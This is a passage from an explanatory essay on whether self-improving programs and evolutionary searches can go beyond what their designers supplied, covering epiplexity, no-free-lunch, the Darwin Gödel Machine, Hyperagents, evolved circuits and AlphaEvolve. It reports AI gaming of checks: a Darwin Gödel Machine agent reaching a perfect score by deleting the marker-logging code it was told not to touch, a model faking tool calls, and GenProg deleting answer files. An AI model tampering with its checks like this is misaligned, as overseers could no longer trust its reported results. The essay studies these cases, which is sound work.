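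The complexity bound does not account for running time. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes that the shortest program for a string may be very slow, while a longer one that contains the string and prints it is fast. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) uses a definition of complexity that counts only programs that output the string within a set number of steps. Under such a definition, a chess program that has to move within a minute may need to be long, although the rules of chess are short. A commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a program can improve itself by finding faster programs that do the same thing, which the complexity bound does not count as a gain.

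### Information for observers with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does count it. They call it epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity", and it is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Suppose the observer wants to describe some data *X* as briefly as possible using only programs that finish within a time limit *T*. The description has two parts. One is a program *P* that assigns a probability to every dataset that might have occurred. The other is the list of bits needed to say which dataset did occur, which is shorter if *P* gave that dataset a high probability. The best program, *P*\*, makes the expected total as small as possible:

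*P*\* = the *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Epiplexity is the length of that program, *S*(*X*) = |*P*\*|. The other part, the time-bounded entropy *H*(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], measures what still looks random to this observer. A million coin flips have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model simply assigns every result the same probability. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has very little of either. When Finzi and colleagues compared equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, because over 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

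By this measure, a deterministic program can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If it stretches 1,000 bits to a million, the Kolmogorov complexity of the result is still at most about 1,000 bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer restricted to efficient methods, the entropy rises by nearly 999,000 bits. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

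This only creates apparent randomness. To look for new structure, the researchers used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change together according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules and 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran them for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

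- Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and it had little epiplexity or entropy.
- Rule 30 produced high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The models made no progress on it.
- Rule 54 produced both. The models kept improving slowly as they received more computation.

The three programs are almost identical and take the same time to run, so neither their length nor their running time explains the difference.

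In a further experiment with rule 54, models with too little computation to simulate every step seemed to learn about the larger patterns that travel along the row and collide, which takes a longer program than the rule itself. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. Knowledge of the larger patterns is useful only to an observer without enough computation for the full calculation.

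A model can also learn a method that the program generating its data never used. In one test, the program chose random probabilities for which of eight symbols would follow which, revealed some of them, and used them all to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict the sequence well, a model had to estimate the hidden probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. The program didn't need to estimate them because it already had them, but the trained models did so about as well as theory allows.

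The case that programs can create new structure is weaker than the case that they can create new randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which they call a very modest amount. They think it likely that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by any amount, but they have not proved it. Their measurements are estimates from training neural networks, and they stress that a model may extract a great deal of structure irrelevant to the task someone cares about. Even so, their definition explains why training AlphaZero was useful. An observer with unlimited time could derive everything in the trained player from the rules, but the training added structure for its designers and everyone else, whose time is limited.

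### No free lunch

Another mathematical argument for confinement concerns search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a problem *f* that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm looks at the candidates it has tried and their scores, then chooses one it has not tried. Let *d* be the sequence of scores it has seen after *m* different candidates. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, adding up over all possible problems gives:

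Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Averaged over all problems, any two algorithms are therefore equally likely to produce a given sequence of scores. If an algorithm does better than random guessing on some problems, it does worse on average on the rest.

Suppose, for example, that there are three sorting routines, A, B and C, and each passes or fails a test. That makes eight possible problems, one for each combination of results. If the program tries A and it passes, four of the eight remain. B passes in two of those and fails in the other two, and so does C. The result for A therefore gives no reason to try B before C or C before B, however the algorithm is designed.

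*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorem forces us to conclude that all algorithms perform equally well only if we believe every possible problem is equally likely. That is an odd thing to believe. With a million candidates that each pass or fail, there are 2 to the power of a million possible problems, and for nearly all of them the shortest description is roughly a list of the million results. Only a vanishingly small minority have a test simple enough for a 1,000-bit program to carry out.

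*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that algorithms can do much better than chance on problems that share structure, and evolution almost certainly exploits such structure. Wolpert and Macready do not dispute this. In their account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets. Whether the confinement claim holds depends on who does the aligning.

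### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks say that the programmer does. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure how much help a search has received. Let *p* be the probability that a blind guess succeeds, and *q* the probability of success with help. Active information is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

*I*₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*)

A 20-bit password has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so a single blind guess succeeds with probability *p* = 2⁻²⁰. Dembski and Marks would say that the problem has 20 bits of difficulty. If someone reveals the first 12 bits, only 256 possibilities remain, the probability of success *q* rises to 2⁻⁸, and the active information is 12 bits. Revealing the whole password gives 20 bits. A misleading hint makes *q* smaller than *p*, so the active information is negative.

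They conclude that a search algorithm cannot create this information, which "results from the action of the programmer" who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) then ask where this help comes from. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) contains a theorem that supports them. For someone with no knowledge of the field, finding a problem on which an algorithm gains *b* bits itself requires at least *b* bits. Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show evidence of a designer), also applies the argument to evolution. He was still defending it in January 2026 on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*.

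The formula is sound, but we cannot tell from it who provided the help. By Dembski and Marks's own calculation, making *Q* blind guesses instead of one adds about log₂ *Q* bits of active information when *Q* is small compared with the number of possibilities. A program that tries 1,024 passwords therefore gains about 10 bits from the extra guesses alone, although its programmer knew nothing about the password.

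Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, reply to a later version of the argument, by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks. They imagine an organism with 1,000 bases of DNA that, at each step, examines the 3,000 sequences differing from its own by one base and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. After one step, it is about 3,000 times as likely as a single blind guess to have reached the fittest possible sequence, whatever the fitness values are. This advantage comes from the number of sequences examined, since about 3,000 blind guesses would do equally well.

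Felsenstein and English make a much stronger point about smoothness. In real organisms, a small change to DNA usually has a limited effect, and two harmful changes together are usually worse than one. They attribute this to ordinary physics, in which distant things interact only weakly. On the smoothest possible surface, with no false peaks, the organism would reach the top within 49 steps from any of about 10¹⁰⁷ starting points. That amounts to roughly 356 bits of active information. Only about 17 of those bits come from the number of sequences examined, and the rest come from the shape of the surface. If physics makes the surface smooth, the programmer of a search algorithm did not supply that information, though someone could still ask who chose the laws of physics.

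A program can also get help during the search. Suppose the password lock reports how many of the 20 bits in each guess are correct. A program can start anywhere, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the count, so it needs at most 21 guesses. Twenty-one blind guesses would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, so the active information is nearly 16 bits. Dembski and Marks would count the programmer's knowledge of how the lock behaves as help, just as they count listening to the tumblers of a safe. They would be right, but the same program opens all 1,048,576 possible locks. Since the programmer's knowledge is the same in every case, the information that distinguishes this password from the others comes from the lock's answers.

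If the designers had written a simulated lock and put their own password in it, it would be fair to accuse them of smuggling in the answer. Many cases lie in between, such as the sorting program from the first section. Its designers write a test that rewards correct, fast routines. If only one of the program's trillion sequences of twenty steps passed, finding it by trying them all would count as 40 bits of active information. The designers would have supplied the test and the computing time, but they could not have written down the routine.

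## How programs rewrite themselves

The sorting program finds its routines by trial and error, but it never improves the way it searches, however long it runs. A program that could improve its own search procedure would reach level three of self-programming, where a system changes the principles it works by. Researchers have been trying to build such programs for about fifty years. If any machine has gone beyond its instructions by programming itself, it should be one of these, so what they could change and what their designers prevented them from changing both matter for the confinement claim.

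### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), from the 1970s, stored mathematical concepts as small Lisp programs. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose concepts, extend them and judge how promising they were. One such rule might be to look at extreme cases. Applying it to the number of divisors a whole number has leads to the primes, which have exactly two.

AM could build on the concepts it added, but it could not add heuristics. Lenat blamed its eventual decline on this, because the heuristics he had written for elementary concepts were of little help with the later ones. In his next program, Eurisko, the heuristics were Lisp objects too, so the program could generate, alter and test them.

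The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first argued in 1987 that much of Eurisko's practical success came from its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics. He repeats the criticism with Ren, Chen and colleagues in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Eurisko could change its rules but had no reliable way of its own to determine which changes had helped.

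Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made a different criticism of AM in 1984, arguing that its performance was impressive but the techniques behind it remained obscure. Lenat already knew about primes when he wrote the heuristics. If nobody can tell how much of a discovery was already present in the heuristics, AM is poor evidence for or against the claim that a program went beyond what its designer supplied.

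### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed replacing the user's judgement with proof. His Gödel machine runs an initial program that deals with its surroundings. A utility function scores how well things go, for example by the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A proof searcher runs alongside the initial program and works through the proofs that follow from a set of axioms. These axioms describe the machine's hardware, code and utility function, and what is known about its surroundings.

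The searcher is looking for a theorem of one particular form. Writing *U* for utility, the machine carries out a rewrite *r* only once it has proved that:

E[*U* | make rewrite *r* now] > E[*U* | keep the present code and go on searching]

The right-hand side makes this rule demanding because continuing the search might turn up a better rewrite. A small improvement therefore does not qualify if it would use too much time or get in the way of a larger one. The proof searcher is also part of the code, so the machine can replace it without help from a second machine, provided the old searcher has proved that the replacement is worth making.

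A sorting program could conceivably prove that a rewrite will help it. Textbooks contain proofs that splitting a list in half and sorting the halves takes far fewer comparisons than swapping neighbours, and a program with millions of lists to sort might also prove that switching will save more time than it takes. But suppose the program is an agent built around a language model, and the rewrite gives it a tool for running tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect depends on the task and how the model was trained, and that a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. The paper concludes that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that such a change will help. Some useful rewrites may also have no proof at all because of incompleteness, which a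 later section covers.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and their colleagues gave up on proof and tested each change instead. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a foundation model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It keeps an archive of the agents it produces, which at first contains only this one. Each cycle goes as follows:

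1. *Choose a parent.* The system draws an agent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scores and few offspring.
2. *Read its failures.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the official tests that a solution had to pass.
3. *Propose a change.* The same model picks one improvement that should help with tasks in general and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
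4. *Edit the code.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. *Test.* The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to another 140.
6. *Store.* The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

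For the draw in the first step, let *a* be the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* the number of working agents it has already produced. Its weight is:

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. With nine offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring. Weak agents therefore keep a small chance of becoming parents.

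One useful change was to the editing tool. The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it. A later agent gained a command that replaces a chosen piece of text and fails if the text occurs more than once, and a large part of the archive descends from that agent. Other agents gained the ability to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to resolve real issues in Python projects, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, and on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. The improvements also held with another model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent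 of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the archive, each agent could build only on the latest working version, and scores reached just 23.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 14.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks. The archive helped because progress often came through agents that looked like failures. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, for example, had scored lower than their own parents.

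In the other test, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never used their improvements on the code. The scores reached 39.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 28.0 per cent on Polyglot. This means 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, came without self-improvement in the strict sense. Letting improved agents do the editing added the remaining 11 and 10 points, but raised the cost of the SWE-bench run from $10,000 to about $22,000. That SWE-bench run was done only once, though three runs on Polyglot gave similar results.

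The agents could not alter the foundation model, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmark or the step in which o1 diagnosed a failure. The designers fixed all of these in advance, and someone could fairly say that the agents only changed the software around a model that other people had trained.

However, the fixed parts did not ensure that the agents did what the designers wanted. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the model wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool. To detect this, their code inserted special markers into the log at each real tool call and checked whether the model's own text imitated them. The agents could not see the checking code and were told not to change the markers, but one earned a perfect score by deleting the code that logged them.

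### Making the improver editable

An agent rewrites itself by programming, so getting better at programming also makes it better at rewriting itself, while getting better at poetry does not. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on this overlap. To use it outside programming, people have to write new instructions for its diagnosis step.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed diagnosis step and put the improvement procedure inside the program it improves. A hyperagent consists of a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that rewrites the code, including its own. The meta agent's initial prompt is a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The archive works much as before.

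The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians. On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the DGM, although nobody had designed it for programming. They then had it work for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the scores on test tasks that the agents had not seen, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

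| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

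The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agent improved at reviewing papers. A coin flip would get roughly half the papers right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the format the scoring program required, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. An existing human-designed reviewing agent, which scored 0.630, is a better comparison than the starting agent's zero.

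The same problem affects the other zeros in that column. Without the archive, the median is 0.0 but the interval reaches 0.560, which suggests that some runs solved the formatting problem and others never did. The robot task gives cleaner evidence that both the archive and the editable meta agent helped. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the test, they had to write rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents' rewards nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those from the customised DGM often taught it only to stand tall.

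Hyperagents scored higher than the customised DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs of each method, this is weak evidence either way. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its exact form can give a *p*-value below 0.05 for five pairs only if one method scores higher in all five. The result suggests that the system can do without the instructions people wrote for the DGM, but it doesn't establish that the system writes better ones.

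### Whether it learned to improve

A higher score could mean that the task agent got better at its job while the meta agent stayed as it was. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved agents to a task they had never met, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce up to *k* new task agents. Then they measured:

imp@*k* = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

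The experiment used *k* = 50 and chose the best agent on separate validation problems. The original meta agent had an imp@50 of 0.0. Agents from the customised DGM, transferred in the same way, also scored 0.0, so their gains on the earlier tasks did not help them improve an agent for this one. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.630. Transferring only their meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only their task agent gave 0.100. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, which makes the improvements.

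Here too the starting score was zero because of formatting, so the meta agents may have learned, among other things, how to satisfy a strict scoring program. The advantage also shrank when the researchers let self-improvement continue on the new task. After 200 iterations, systems that started from evolved hyperagents scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Earlier experience made the search faster, but there is no clear evidence that it let the system reach a higher score.

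The code does show signs of a changed approach. Without being told to, meta agents created a log of scores and a memory that later generations could consult. One entry records that the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers, that its accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent, and that the previous changes had over-corrected. A program that keeps such notes can detect at least one kind of failure in its own revisions, though here the scores came from the fixed evaluation.

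In a smaller experiment, the researchers let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, the hyperagents arrived at versions of upper confidence bound selection, which gives each option a bonus that shrinks as that option is tried more often. The average score across the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the evolved rules and 0.532 with the rule people wrote, but these differences were not significant either.

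Zhang and colleagues kept the tasks, foundation models and evaluation fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

The table places the systems so far on the three levels of self-programming.

| System | Can edit | Cannot edit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Its concepts | Its heuristics | Two |
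| Eurisko | Its concepts and heuristics | The user's judgement, on which it relied | Three, with help |
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher | Its hardware | Three, in theory |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The foundation model, the diagnosis step, the choice of parents, the benchmark | Two, partly three |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that makes the changes | The foundation model, the evaluation, the number of iterations and, outside one experiment, the choice of parents | Three |

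The DGM falls between two levels. Its agents add new tools and use any skill they have gained to make later edits, but a fixed step determines what they change.

### Later systems

Several systems from 2026 reached much higher scores without changing the foundation model. The DGM bases each edit on one failed attempt at one task, so the edit may address a chance failure rather than a fault in the agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, which helps to identify a recurring weakness. It can also compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive, then adapt the useful part to its own code.

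With these changes, an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, went from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The same scaffold scored 96.9 per cent when Liu and colleagues ran it with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The smaller model's parameters did not change, so the original scaffold had kept it from scoring higher.

High benchmark scores call for some caution when the same benchmark guided the search. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that adaptation to the test can look like general progress if researchers use related tasks to build the changes, choose among them and report the result.

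*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using a benchmark. ELITE analyses the agent's source code and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent agent and uses simple scripts to discard versions that don't run. A language model then reads the remaining versions, identifies which changes would complement or obstruct one another, and writes a single new agent that combines the compatible ones. If the new agent fails a stricter set of checks, ELITE keeps the parent.

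On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE's score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, although it received no information about how its agents had performed. The DGM reached 86.7 per cent on the same tasks, a lead of less than one task, and took nearly nine times as long. Eurisko's user had to tell it which changes helped. In ELITE, the foundation model made that judgement, using what it had learned in training about good code. The scripts were also essential, because performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the validity checks.

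None of these systems changes its own weights, the parameters learned in training, but others do. Zhou and colleagues' survey lists SWE-RL and Agent-RLVR, which update a model's parameters using feedback from programming tasks, and Tool-R0, which trains one model to invent tasks and another to solve them with tools. The idea is much older than language models. In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe a network Schmidhuber proposed in 1993 that takes errors or rewards as inputs and learns to modify its own weights.

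Changes to the model's weights, which the DGM left frozen, are harder to inspect than changes to code. A new tool is a few lines of code that someone can read and delete, whereas a change to the weights can affect every decision the model makes. Zhou and colleagues note that deeper changes are harder to trace to a cause and harder to undo. In standard reinforcement learning, the training algorithm also stays as people wrote it. The DGM's designers considered agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new foundation model, but left this for later because of the computing power required.

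### Whether something always stays fixed

The definition of self-programming led to a regress at level three, because each program that makes changes would need another program to change it. Hyperagents stop the regress by having the program that makes the changes also edit itself.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as the hardware, the execution environment or the objective. A defender of the confinement claim can also repeat that, at every step, some part of the system does the rewriting without being rewritten itself.

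Some part of a program has to stay fixed at each step of a rewrite, but it need not be the same part every time. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form the processor can run, can translate its own replacement, which can then do the same for the next version. After enough rounds, none of the original compiler may be left. Any line of software in a Gödel machine could eventually be gone too. Only the hardware has to remain, because the machine cannot rebuild it, not because the logic of self-reference requires it.

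A fixed part such as the Python language also rules out hardly anything, because Python is general-purpose. The complexity bound from the previous section still applies, but it excludes almost nothing of interest, because these systems start with a model of perhaps tens of billions of parameters and receive test results from outside.

The foundation model restricts a system in a different way. It makes some edits likely and others so unlikely that no practical search would find them, although it makes no program impossible to write. Knowing that the model is frozen isn't enough to tell how tight this restriction is, as the jump from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent shows. A fixed evaluation determines which changes survive. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their fixed tasks and scores may explain why the hyperagents stopped improving.

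Keeping some parts fixed can also help a system achieve more. The DGM made almost no progress without its hand-written rule for keeping and choosing agents, and ELITE failed without its scripts. A system free to alter those parts could have damaged them early and never recovered. The freedom to edit everything therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will make progress in the limited time it has.

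The defender has a stronger case about what these systems have found. Replacing a piece of text, keeping notes, trying a task several times and favouring options with few trials are standard techniques that almost certainly appeared in the foundation models' training data. The agents in the DGM and Hyperagents started without these techniques, but people had already thought of them.

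## Solutions their designers did not foresee

Unlike the self-rewriting agents, some older searches had no human designs to copy. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit from random settings and could not fully explain how it worked. Cases like his test the substantive version of the confinement claim, that a machine can reach only what its designers foresaw.

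### An evolved circuit

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The input was a square wave (a voltage that jumps between two levels) at either 1 or 10 kilohertz. The output had to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock or a few external components, but Thompson allowed neither.

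Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire by writing bits into its memory. Each cell performs a simple logical operation and can pass signals to its four neighbours. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while the faster tone repeats every 100 microseconds.

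Thompson's program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. Writing *i*ₜ for the total from burst *t*, the score was, apart from a constant factor:

| *k*₁ Σ *i*ₜ (1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ Σ *i*ₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal, so a circuit scores well if its average output differs between the tones, whichever tone gives the higher output. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents it chose by rank, often splicing two strings together and flipping two or three bits in each. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴²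 possible strings.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. In one of these, the logic unit sent its result nowhere, yet fixing its value made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

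The chip's makers designed its transistors to be fully on or fully off, so that engineers could treat each cell as a piece of logic. The evolved circuit instead relied on continuous physical properties that vary with temperature, and it began to make errors outside the 10-degree range that the laboratory had passed through during the experiment.

The chip's makers modelled it as digital, but Thompson had deliberately dropped the usual design rules so that the physics of the silicon could contribute. He expected something unconventional, but he did not foresee these particular effects. He supplied all 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, but what a configuration does also depends on the silicon, and nobody had listed the silicon's effects. When he loaded the best configuration into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

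The search also had no representation of how a digital circuit is supposed to work, so it could not have detected that it had departed from the digital model. The blindness claim therefore holds at the same point where the search escaped confinement.

### An accidental radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a stranger case. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25 kilohertz and without capacitors. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. With *a* for the strength of the output, *f* for its average frequency, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ for the lowest and highest of 20 readings, the score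 for frequencies above 60 hertz was:

*a* + *k* (*f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ) (*f*ₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ − |*f*ₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ − *f*|)

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed stable for the two milliseconds of each measurement. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

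*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes the radio as a system that constructed its own sensor independently of a human designer. This slightly overstates its independence, since people had made the board and switched on the computers, but nobody had intended either to be part of a radio.

Bird and Layzell think this could not happen in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify every way a simulated circuit's surroundings can affect it, and nothing else can become a sensor. On their view, the confinement claim would roughly hold in simulations but not in the physical world. But programmers don't always know all the effects their code allows.

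### Surprises in simulations

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who run evolution on computers. Lehman and colleagues chose these from 90 submissions as greatest hits, so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often.

In one account, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they used a simulator to build up a large stock of gaits. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and had the program keep the fastest gait for each combination of fractions. Their scheme included a combination of zero for all six feet, which they assumed would stay empty. The program filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

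The other involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. One of its repaired sorting programs always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, like the routine imagined in the first section. In another experiment, the goal was to make a program's output match correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, that candidate and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

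Lehman and colleagues distinguish legitimate solutions that exceed expectations, such as the elbow-walking gait, from those that exploit a badly chosen score. Both kinds are evidence against the claim that a search finds only what its designers foresaw, though only the first gives the designers something they wanted.

### Program search with language models

Thompson's program flipped bits at random. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose the changes. A user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, usually a naive one, and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. The system puts some of the better programs into a prompt, and a model writes modified versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system saves only the highest-ranking correct programs for use in later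 prompts. It also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the model as the source of variation.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). Google DeepMind reported that the method needs 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The textbook method needs 64, because the product has 16 entries and each is the sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is also a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

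Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Applying it at ten nested levels multiplies matrices with about a million rows using 48¹⁰ multiplications instead of 49¹⁰, or 19 per cent fewer. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the results with the definition of the matrix product.

AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found the method with 48 multiplications. People supplied the goal, the starting code and the test, but not the improved search program or the method. The approach does not depend on one company's models, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

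### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026, language models were also proving theorems that nobody had proved before. Company announcements of such results are hard to judge because they rarely disclose failed attempts or how much human experts helped. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested models under fixed conditions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he judged especially interesting and difficult. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time, with no human guidance.

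A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five and cost more than $220,000.

One of the extra three was the oldest problem in the collection, which Erdős traced to 1931. It concerns sets of *n* different whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, *N*, is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction brought *N* down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has an *N* below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

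The answer to Problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra solved within the budget, was also unexpected. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists, but the model proved that it does not. It succeeded in all six of its attempts. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six proofs contained three distinct arguments, which would be odd if the model were reproducing a memorised proof.

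The checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the statement people supplied and adds no assumptions. This leaves very little doubt that the five proofs are correct. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten other results that OpenAI announced in August. Those also had Lean proofs, but none had gone through peer review at the time.

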